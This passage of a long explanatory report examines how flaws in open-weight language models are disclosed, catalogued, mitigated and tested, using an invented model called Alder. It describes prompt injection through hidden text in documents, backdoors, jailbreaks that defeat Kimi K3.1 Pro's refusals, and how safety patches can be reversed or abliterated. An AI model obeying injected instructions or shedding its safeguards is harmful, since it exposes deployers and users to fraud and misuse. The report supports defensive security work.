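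The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 and built an open-source reporting form, also called FLARE-AI. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the third stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence might be a crime. Otherwise, the form shows only the fields that fit the case, six of which are compulsory.

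The result is a machine-readable file that the reporter can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and by default it keeps no copy of the report. It also scans free text for personal information and can send developers the full technical details while sending public databases less. Both features would help with a report about the telephone number in Alder.

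Security researchers tested early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the problems that came up. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster responses. They consulted mainly North Americans and Europeans. The consultation included OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which make some of the most popular or capable open-weight models.

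A recipient may also dispute that the behaviour is a flaw. Any model makes mistakes, so one bad answer is weak evidence of a flaw. Cattell and colleagues propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to settle such disputes. The developer publishes an extended model card stating the model's intent and scope, and unexpected behaviour outside them counts as a flaw. The reporter has to support the claim with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settles disagreements between the two. Organisers tried a version of this at the hacker convention DEF CON 32 in 2024, giving participants detailed model cards and a panel to hear disputes.

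These systems help less when a model has no responsible vendor. The hobbyist who quantized Alder-Claims may have no security contact and may never read her messages. If her page doesn't say what the model is for, a panel would have only Alder's own card to judge it by. With FLARE-AI, a finder could still report her file to a coordinator, a public database and Hugging Face, which helped develop the system. But none of them would have to act, and the finder could not use the form to identify her users or the models others made from hers. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning.

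In that situation, the hub may be the only party able to protect users, for example by adding a label to the hobbyist's page. If it agrees to do so by a certain date, the finder can wait until then. If it declines or doesn't answer, the finder should publish the warning straight away.

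## Where are model flaws recorded, and do users act on the warnings?

A public warning about Alder helps deployers only if they can tell whether it applies to their copy and what to do next. For ordinary software, they would look for an advisory, which lists the affected products and the steps users should take. The main step is usually to install an update. An advisory for an open-weight model can't include that step, so its other contents matter more.

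### What an advisory for a model needs

*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, proposes a machine-readable notice for flaws in models. It adapts VEX, a format that software vendors use to state whether a vulnerability affects a given product. The notice would identify the exact model version and the stage of development where the problem arose. It would also give a status (affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation) and a reason for that status, for example that guardrails are in place or that someone has "tuned out" the problem.

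Some of these values could mislead users of open-weight models. Alder 1.1 may be "fixed", but the file that people downloaded as Alder 1.0 never will be, so each status has to refer to a hash and not just a name. Guardrails protect only the product that has them, and "tuned out" is a risky reason to call a model unaffected because fine-tuning often hides a flaw without removing it.

An advisory for Alder might look like this. All the details are invented, and a real notice would print the hashes in full.

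| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Alder follows instructions hidden in documents it reads |
| Affected file | Alder 1.0, revision 4e1b07, hash beginning 9c27f0 |
| Derivatives | Alder-Claims and one 4-bit copy of it: affected (hashes attached). 960 others: unknown |
| Conditions | Outsiders can supply text to the model, and its output can trigger a payment, message or command without a person's approval |
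| Fix | None exists for Alder 1.0. Nobody can repair copies already downloaded. Fine-tuning or quantizing the model may not remove the flaw |
| Mitigation | Have a person approve every payment. Stripping hidden text from documents cut successful attacks from 355 in 500 tests to 110 |
| Replacement | Alder 1.1, hash beginning 51d8aa. The attack succeeded in 3 of 500 tests |

Many readers can stop after reading the conditions. Someone who uses Alder on a laptop to draft speeches doesn't need to do anything, but the insurance company has to act that day. Without the statement that no fix exists, which a developer may be tempted to leave out, a deployer might keep running Alder 1.0 and wait for an update. The test results show that the replacement is much more resistant but not immune.

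### Should a model flaw get a CVE identifier?

An advisory also needs an identifier, so that people can tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. The CVE list has provided identifiers for flaws in ordinary software since 1999. MITRE, a research organisation, maintains the list, and approved organisations, including many software vendors, assign the identifiers. Security scanners use these identifiers to look up known vulnerabilities automatically.

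NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems for weaknesses, objects to CVE identifiers for most model flaws. For each candidate, the team asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and remedy it. It expects both answers to be no in almost all cases, and compares a model to a database that works as designed behind a badly written website.

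The question about specificity is a good test, but some accidental flaws would pass it. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more of some books than models of similar size. A deployer would learn more from a record naming that model than from a general warning that models memorize text. NVIDIA also argues that CVEs are for fixable weaknesses, which would exclude most flaws in released weights. But the checkm8 flaw in older iPhones, which Apple could not patch, has an identifier, CVE-2019-8900. An identifier can still help people find out that they need a replacement.

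The security company Palo Alto Networks wants existing systems such as CVE to include a catalogue of AI security risks, with identifiers. Its *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) criticizes the CVE Program for covering vulnerabilities but leaving out harmful objects such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. NVIDIA is fairly close to this position on backdoors, its one possible exception, though it often prefers to handle them by checking where files and data came from. The two companies differ more on leaked training data, which Palo Alto Networks would include in the catalogue and NVIDIA would leave to application developers.

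Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose recording security flaws and safety hazards separately. Security flaws would get CVE identifiers, and a reporter could appeal to the CVE Program if the model's provider refused to assign one. Safety hazards, such as harmful or biased output outside the model's intended use, would get a new "CFE" number from a neutral committee. Revealing personal information in violation of the model card would count as a security flaw, so the telephone number in Alder could get a CVE identifier under this scheme but probably not under NVIDIA's.

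The scheme gives developers a lot of control over what counts as a hazard, because they write the model card. One of the paper's examples of a scope statement is "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." That would at least warn deployers, but a developer could use similar wording to keep an embarrassing problem from being recorded as a hazard.

The CVE Program has not settled which AI problems should receive a CVE. Its revised rules apply to any technology, including AI, according to its workshop notes (CVE Program, 2024). But when its AI Working Group surveyed members on the question, the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to its minutes (CVE Program, 2025).

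By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when to assign identifiers for problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security vendor Zafran, describes an early conclusion that a prompt injection would generally not qualify for an identifier if it only gets past a detector, but could if it exposes personal data.

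The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI in July 2026 about the surge of ordinary software flaws that AI tools now find. Participants reached no clear consensus on how far to change the programme.

If the application-first view prevails, someone who finds the hidden-instruction flaw could probably get a CVE for the insurance company's claims software. The record would be listed under that software, so another company building on Alder would have little reason to look it up.

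### What a model hub checks

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone changes the repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. If it finds an unsafe file, it shows visitors a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. Once the owner does, the repository appears safe again. That is fair to new visitors, but people who already have the file may never learn about the warning.

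Much of the scanning concerns pickle, a common format for model weights that can run code when a program loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub displays the outside code each pickle file calls on, so users can check it for anything suspicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes an additional check by the security company JFrog, which looks for signs that code inside model files is malicious, since such code is often harmless. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are not malicious and that some malicious models are not marked.

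None of these scans tests how a model answers prompts. Alder would pass every scan if its files contained only numbers, even if the model had a trained-in backdoor and had memorized someone's phone number.

The hub's other measures can apply to behaviour, but they are not designed for reporting security flaws:

- **Labels.** Owners can mark a model "Not For All Audiences", a tag that Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes as a way to help people avoid violent and sexual content. It doesn't indicate whether a model is easy to jailbreak.
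- **Reports.** Anyone can report a repository as an ethical problem, a legal problem, not working or "other". Hugging Face's *Moderation* says that this opens a public discussion, so a finder who wants to give deployers ten days to prepare can't use it.
- **Gated access.** Hugging Face lets owners require people to request access before they download a model. Owners can withdraw access later, which does nothing to copies already downloaded. But Hugging Face also gives owners a list of the users they have approved, so Alder's developer would know whom to warn first.
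- **Takedowns.** ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces a rule that allows immediate action against content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. That might cover a model with a backdoor for writing malware. It can hardly cover every model that a jailbreak can push into writing malware, or few chat models would be left on the hub.

A developer can describe a behavioural flaw in the model card, but people who download the model through a program may never open that page.

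### Where flagged models turn up

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) measured how far flagged models have spread. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in a public database by January 2026. The flags cover files that can run code when loaded, hidden changes to a model's architecture, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. They don't cover jailbreaks, memorized text or backdoors from poisoned training data.

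The team searched GitHub for the exact names of these models, then looked for derivatives and hosted applications on Hugging Face.

| Where the team looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Parents of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
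| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, a small classifier that labels text as positive or negative, appears in all four places. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 GitHub repositories refer to it. One belongs to Activepieces, an automation platform that uses the classifier in a plug-in and publishes ready-to-run packages of its software.

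Only four of the classifier's 24 derivatives had moved to safetensors, which replaces the unsafe file format. Protect AI had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives in the study. Scanners had not checked most of the classifier's derivatives, so the other 376 are not necessarily safe. The total of 419 is probably too low, because it includes only models whose uploaders declared a parent.

### How programs load them

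Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. They mapped how each flagged model's name moved through the program and used software to find recurring patterns. Some programs passed the name straight to a loading function. Others first stored it in a variable, passed it through a custom function, or used it only under certain conditions.

None of the patterns checked the file's hash or origin. The conditions checked practical matters, such as whether the computer already had a copy.

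For 289 of the flagged models, the team also checked whether the code would load the dangerous part of the model. Of the 554 relevant places it found in the code, 553 matched the conditions for the flaw that Protect AI had reported. Unsafe files accounted for 533 of these. In 272 of the 533, the program used a loading function without a safeguard, and in the other 261 it omitted or switched off an available safeguard. Separately, 48 places explicitly allowed the program to run code supplied with the model.

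The figure of 261 may overstate the danger. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch, a widely used AI library, has restricted what pickle files can do by default. A program that omits the setting is therefore at much greater risk on an older version than on a current one.

### Did users ignore the warnings?

These results don't show whether users acted on the warnings. A reference to a flagged model in code doesn't prove that anyone ran the program or that an attacker exploited it. The most-referenced flagged model, with 976 references, is one Hugging Face made for automated tests. The study also doesn't compare the date of each reference with the date of the flag, so some developers may have chosen a model before it was flagged and never looked at its page again.

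There is no comparison group either. If 40% of similar unflagged models appeared in public code, 22.1% might mean that the warnings work quite well. A better test would follow projects over time and compare how often they drop models after a flag with how often they drop unflagged models.

Some developers may have seen a warning and decided it didn't matter. The flagged models include YOLO11, an image-recognition model on the page of its maker, Ultralytics. A user who trusts Ultralytics might reasonably assume that the file format triggered the flag.

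Many others probably never saw a warning, because their programs download models by name and the warning is on a web page. Tools such as npm audit and Dependabot check a software project's packages against published advisories and alert the developer to a match, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They suggest that download functions should warn users, or require approval, before fetching a flagged model. Many AI libraries rely on the same few functions, so a few changes could reach many projects.

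Such a check would need machine-readable advisories that list the hashes of affected files. The insurance company would then get a warning the next time it downloaded Alder 1.0. The hobbyist's users would get one only if somebody had found her file and added its hash to the advisory.

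## What can those who run a flawed model do about it?

Many deployers will never read the advisory for Alder 1.0, because their programs download models without showing a warning. Suppose the insurance company has read it, and knows that Alder follows instructions hidden in documents and that nobody can repair the weights it downloaded. The company can restrict what the model can reach, filter its inputs and outputs, add a patch to its own copy, or replace the model. It will probably need to combine these, because restricting access can take an afternoon but switching models may take months.

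| Flaw | Restrict access | Filter | Add-on patch | Replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of the company's product | Little help if the answer itself does the harm | Helps, mostly on outputs | Helps in tests so far | Helps if the new model resists the attack |
| Prompt injection | Limits the damage, whatever the wording | Stops some attacks | Barely tested | Helps if the new model resists the attack |
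| Backdoor | Limits what an agent can do | Needs a known trigger or a recognisable result | Not covered by the tests below | Works if the new file is clean |
| Memorized text | Limits who can ask, and how often | Catches close matches | Not covered by the tests below | Works if the new model never learned the text |

### Restrict what the model can reach

A fraudster's hidden instruction costs the company money only because Alder-Claims can approve payments. The company can withdraw that permission and have a person approve each payment. It can also restrict the model to the file of the customer whose claim it is handling, and block the model's server from connecting to the internet. These limits work however the attacker words the instruction, because ordinary software enforces them outside the model.

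A cap on automatic payments is cheaper than checking every bill. The expected loss is

loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose fraudsters submit 20 doctored bills a month for $3,000 each. In the invented advisory, the attack worked 71% of the time, and 22% of the time after the company stripped hidden text from documents. If the company caps automatic payments at $200, the fraudsters may switch to $200 bills.

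| | No filter | Hidden text stripped |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $42,600 | $13,200 |
| $200 cap | $2,840 | $880 |

The cap helps more than the filter here, but fraudsters could respond by sending more bills, so the company should also limit the number of automatic payments. The main drawback is the staff time required. If 1,500 honest bills a month exceed the cap and each takes five minutes to check, staff would spend 125 hours a month checking them.

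Access limits also help against a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. For example, an agent on a server with no outside connection cannot send passwords to an attacker. But no permission setting stops Alder from writing malicious software for a user who claims to be a novelist, or from reciting a telephone number.

The company can test the limits without a working attack. A tester can assume that an attacker controls the model completely, log in with the model's account and try the forbidden actions directly. In October 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency recommended similar precautions in voluntary guidance, which urged frontier developers to strengthen their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

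### Filter inputs and outputs

An input filter checks or changes text before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before anyone sees or acts on it. The simplest filters look for particular strings. The company could delete a known backdoor trigger from incoming text, or block any reply containing the memorized telephone number. These filters can miss the number if the model writes it out in words, and they can't remove a trigger such as the date.

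Jailbreaks can be worded in too many ways for a blocklist to cover, so deployers use classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard, models that label text as safe or unsafe. Checking the output is often easier than checking the prompt, because malicious code looks much the same whether the user asked for it as part of a novel or a stage play. An attacker may still get past the classifier by asking for the answer in an unusual encoding.

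Classifiers can label the same text differently. Han and Takahashi had three general-purpose language models label 275,966 answers, and all three gave the same label for only 22.4% of them. A dedicated classifier may be more reliable, but a deployer should test this on its own traffic.

Filters also block some legitimate messages. Suppose the company's chat page receives 20,000 messages a day, 20 of them attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of other messages would stop 18 attacks and about 200 legitimate messages. The company therefore needs two test sets, one of attacks that include new rewordings and one of legitimate past messages. If the filter is itself downloadable, testers should also get many attempts against it, since attackers can practice on their own copies.

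### A patch in front of the prompt

An add-on patch is a small file that a deployer installs alongside a model or merges into their own copy of it. It is a mitigation rather than a true patch because the released weights still contain the flaw.

One kind of patch works on the model's input. A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) add 50 more lists before those of the prompt. The added lists act rather like a standing instruction, but training sets their numbers, which need not correspond to any words. For Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800, about 0.003% as many as the model. The patch file is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model.

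Training the patch requires a safer reference model, which the developer may be able to use only through an API. The software first adjusts the prefix so that the flawed model becomes more likely to give the reference model's safe answers. It minimises

loss = −Σ log *p*(safe answer | prefix, prompt)

It then trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the reference model's safe answer more likely relative to the flawed model's unsafe one. This training changes only the prefix, and took about 1.7 hours of GPU time for Llama-2-7B.

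The team tested the method on harmful requests by fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to be overly compliant and sending each model 320 requests. The unpatched models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of them. A written instruction to answer safely cut this to 28–57%, and the patch cut it to zero. With no failures in 320 tests, the true rate of unsafe answers to similar requests is probably below 1%.

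However, a model that refused everything would get the same score, and the paper reports no test of whether the patched models still answered harmless requests that sound dangerous. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model, rose from about 2.2 to 9. The safe reference models had identical scores and refusals could account for the rise, so the writing may not have become worse.

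The team did test the models' general knowledge after applying a separate set of patches against toxic language. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by 0.6 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.1 for Llama-3-8B, but by 5.4 for Aya-23-8B.

The patch against harmful answers also stopped three kinds of jailbreak that had always worked on the unpatched models. One of these attacks was limited to five attempts per request, and another was a simplified version of GCG. Arif and colleagues leave open how well the patch would work against stronger adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

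Patches for different flaws also interfere with each other. On Llama-2-7B, a patch against toxic language reduced the share of test prompts that produced any toxic text from 100% to 43%. Training the same patch further to reduce gender bias and refuse harmful requests raised that share to 85%. Averaging three separately trained patches left it at 99%, and the model responded safely to harmful requests slightly less often than it had with no patch. A developer could not keep issuing new patches of this kind and expect the old ones to keep working.

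### One patch for a family of models

Arif and colleagues trained a separate patch for each model. Han and Takahashi instead calculated one patch from an original chat model and applied it to that model's fine-tuned descendants. If this method worked for Alder, the hobbyist would not have to wait for the insurance company to repair Alder-Claims.

Their method, Safety Direction Adapter, needs no training. It runs harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and records the internal representation at the end of each prompt. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, which the method scales to a length of 1 and calls *v*. It then changes selected weight matrices *W* in the fine-tuned model by

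Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

This strengthens whatever part of the matrix's output lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a matrix outputs (5, 3), *v* is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, the patched matrix outputs (6, 3). The change to each matrix has rank 1, so two lists of numbers are enough to store it. The main version of the method calculates a separate *v* for each layer.

The researchers scored models before and after patching on resistance to harmful requests, resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. Higher scores are better on all four.

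| Fine-tuned models | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Four relatives of Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The larger models' average over the four scores fell slightly, while the small models' ability was unchanged. The small models' result is only weakly reassuring, because even the original Llama-3.2-1B chat model scored only 16.9 out of 100. Three of the eight Llama relatives got worse overall. For one of them, Vikhr-Instruct, calculating *v* with ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts changed the result from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5.

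These figures depend on automated judges, and using one judge instead of the majority of three could turn some safety gains into losses. The tests also used fixed prompts, so they don't show how well the patch would resist jailbreaks tuned to it. A deployer could run the same four checks on its own derivative, then add attacks designed for the patched version.

### A patch trained on damaged models

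TRACE, the method of Li and colleagues, also produces one patch per original model. It is for models whose refusals fine-tuning has weakened or destroyed. The patch is a LoRA adapter that the deployer adds to the weights. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the patch switched off, train the model on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary tasks. This damages its refusals a little more each time.
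2. Freeze the damaged model, switch the patch on, and train only the patch, so that the combination refuses the harmful requests and still does the ordinary tasks.

The patch therefore has to work on a model at many stages of damage. When the researchers trained it only on the undamaged model, fine-tuned models answered safely 16% of the time. When they trained it only on the most damaged version, the models did so 9% of the time. The full method reached 100% in the same test. Leaving ordinary tasks out of either step made the model repeat the same few tokens.

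The patch raised the rate of safe answers to between 94% and 100% on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B that had answered safely at most 20% of the time. Accuracy on the tasks users had trained for changed by at most 1.7 points, and Llama's MMLU score fell by 0.33. Learning the patch took about 21 minutes, and applying it took less than half a second.

TRACE had the strongest results of the three methods, but the team designed it for companies that fine-tune models for customers and keep both the weights and the patch private. The team did not test adaptive attacks or borderline requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Every refusal in the patch's training data was the same sentence, so a deployer should check whether the patched model also gives that refusal to legitimate requests, such as those from a crime writer.

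None of the three methods was designed for the flaw in the insurance company's advisory. They mainly restore refusals or reduce offensive text, and only one of the 15 test sets in Han and Takahashi's study was about prompt injection.

### Why a weight holder can ignore the patch

These methods don't contradict the claim that nobody can patch released weights, because they protect only the copies whose owners install them. Someone who wants malicious software can run Alder without the prefix. If he receives a model with a TRACE patch merged in, he can subtract the patch or download the original.

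He can even reverse Safety Direction Adapter by setting λ to −1, which changes the output in the example from (5, 3) to (0, 3) and so removes the part along *v*. People make abliterated models in much the same way. Han and Takahashi therefore want to control who gets the patches, which would make them harder to distribute to every deployer. The restriction may not achieve much, since anyone with the original chat model can calculate a similar direction.

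A small patch could still help if its size led more deployers to install it. In the earlier starting case, raising the share who install a fix from 40% to 80% would reduce the remaining exposure from 82% to 64%. But if attackers with their own copies of the model made half of all attempts, 82% would remain even with 80% of deployers installing the fix.

The insurance company can also secretly shuffle and rescale the weights, but only if it fine-tunes Alder again and keeps the result private.

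### Replace the model

A new model can be free of any given kind of flaw, including a backdoor or a memorized telephone number. But a higher version number is weak evidence that the developer fixed a particular problem.

Tests by Arif and colleagues allow a small comparison between Llama-2-7B and its successor, Llama-3-8B. They gave base models without added safety training prompts known to provoke toxic language, and sampled 25 answers to each prompt. At least one answer was toxic for 99.2% of the prompts with Llama-2-7B and 98.3% with Llama-3-8B. In Han and Takahashi's tests, the official Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.0 for resisting harmful requests, below the 64.0 of the older Qwen3-1.7B, though the large difference in size makes that comparison rough. Cooper and colleagues found that newer Llama models also tended to memorize more book text. None of these comparisons involves a developer trying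 to fix a specific reported attack, which one would expect to give better results.

The company should therefore run the attack from the advisory, and reworded versions of it, on Alder 1.1 before switching. It should also repeat its other safety tests, because the new model may have flaws that the old one lacked.

People can keep using old versions long after a developer has moved on. Programs were still fetching Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's page when the company deleted it, almost two years after the model's release. Llama 3.1 70B had more than 100,000 downloads in one month, ten months after Meta released it. Download figures exclude everyone who keeps running a copy they already have.

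### What makes switching expensive

The new model may be free, but the insurance company has to repeat its fine-tuning, rewrite its prompts, adjust its filters and check a sample of claims by hand. If Alder 1.1 is larger, the company may also need more memory. Patches made for the old model may not work on the new one. The company will probably run both models for a few weeks, and afterwards it has to delete the old one from its servers and backups, or someone may restore it by mistake.

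A company that uses an unmodified model and has good automated tests could switch much faster. One that has built the model into several products must first find all the copies. American companies can download a Chinese open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Replacing such derivatives "can take months of work", according to a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November with the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

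Smalley (2026) gives a longer estimate in the news article *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, which says the report warns that removing Chinese models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, those estimates describe an earlier pattern with foreign hardware. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American phone networks. Replacing a model doesn't require removing physical equipment, so that figure is a poor guide to what one company would pay. Replacing models across a whole economy could still take years, because many organisations don't know which models their suppliers use.

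The committees also want to reduce American dependence on Chinese AI. They want the United States to build its own open-weight models, and they recommend barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their case for acting early is stronger if replacement is slow and expensive, so their estimates need independent checking. They also recommend an AI bill of materials, which would help both them and the insurance company, although they are concerned with where a model comes from and the company with a specific flaw. The company can also make its next switch cheaper by keeping its training letters, prompts and test results separate from Alder and reusable with any model.

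## How can flaws be found or prevented before release?

Before release, Alder's developer holds the only copy of the model, so a repair reaches every copy. If a tester finds a flaw at that stage, the developer can clean the training data, retrain the model or cancel the release. After release, nobody can recall the weights, and the insurance company has to work around them.

### What testers have to assume

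A company that hosts its model can test the whole product, including its filters, per-user message limits, and abuse monitoring. A jailbreak that gets past the model still fails if the output filter blocks the answer. If a later jailbreak gets past both, the company can respond the next day.

Someone who downloads Alder can run it without any of those protections. Alder's testers should therefore switch off the filters and make as many attempts as they can. They also have to alter the weights, because some people who download the model will do so. Besides fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging, quantization and distillation among the changes that can weaken a model's safeguards. They add that the field has no standard procedure for such tests.

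Future attacks are harder to allow for. People may still be attacking Alder 1.0 in 2030, with techniques nobody has invented yet. Testers can't try those techniques, but they can leave a safety margin. If an altered Alder comes close to a level its developer considers dangerous, the developer should expect somebody to eventually push it past that level.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI simulated a well-funded attacker by training the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, then measured the result. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

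For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The model could browse the web during this training. For cybersecurity, the team trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

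OpenAI then compared the altered models with other open and closed models. The altered models did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already rated below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's internal rules call for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capability that anyone could download, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

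Comparing the altered model with o3 tests whether it is dangerous in itself, and comparing it with other open-weight models tests whether its release gives attackers anything new. The second standard gets easier to meet as open-weight models improve. If ten releases each raise the best available score on a hazard test by three points, none is a large advance, but together they raise it by thirty.

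The scores are now out of date. In a comparison by Amazon (2026), the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7% on a test of scientific work, while GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model than o3, scored 6.3%. A developer releasing a model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to repeat the experiment rather than rely on OpenAI's 2025 conclusion.

The method also has limits. It covered two fields and gives no information about backdoors or memorized text. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in the outcome. The team could find only the worst case that its own training methods could reach. Few attackers in 2025 could match OpenAI's expertise, so the estimate probably overstated the risk at the time, but it will do so less as attackers' methods improve.

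### What developers reported in 2026

As late as March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing some of the training data that had made the model good at hacking and publishing the effect.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model improved at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody was deliberately training it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept ordinary coding tasks.

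Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The table combines figures from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

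| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

Few developers publish such a comparison. It shows that removing the data had a modest effect. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and the removal prevented 9.5 of those, about a sixth. K3.1 Pro also started from K3's weights, so the removal could not affect anything K3 had already learned. Neither Maier nor Constantin mentions a test of whether fine-tuning the model on security data, which is easy to find, could restore the missing skill.

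Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the uncut version would have scored above it. Moonshot also argued that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison is less reassuring, because the companies hosting those models can block or ban people who misuse them.

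British and American government AI testing bodies had jointly tested the earlier K3 in July. One benchmark in their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), measured whether a model could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

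Three months later, Moonshot had made the same weights much better at hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The July assessment may have been right about K3 as it stood, but it was a poor guide to what someone with the weights and a lot of money could turn K3 into. Casper and colleagues call the gap between the two a capability overhang. Malicious fine-tuning tests are meant to measure it, though few attackers could afford a training run on Moonshot's scale.

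Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. The comparison in its launch announcement covers twelve benchmarks of coding, science and office work, none of which measures safety. High scores on these benchmarks don't show how Ergo behaves after malicious fine-tuning or how much private text it has memorized. Testing for both is, if anything, more important when a model is more capable.

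### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers send Alder 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. A handy approximation for *n* clean trials is

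upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

An upper bound of 0.1% sounds small, but a popular model handles a lot of requests.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still permits in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Even these bounds hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 requests are 30 different tricks with a hundred small variations of each, and the variations of a trick tend to work or fail together, the testers have closer to 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%.

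The larger problem is that attackers choose their inputs. A failure rate is an average over some set of prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can then reuse and share it. Even 3,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out a 0.1% failure rate, and at that rate someone who makes 3,000 blind attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker with the weights can search more efficiently than this, by using software to calculate from them which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to complying.

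A model can refuse almost all direct requests for dangerous help and still comply when someone tries to bypass its safeguards. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers used one short piece of text chosen to defeat its refusals. The paper came out on 9 November, five days after Moonshot released the weights. If Moonshot had learned of the flaw in October, it could still have delayed the release.

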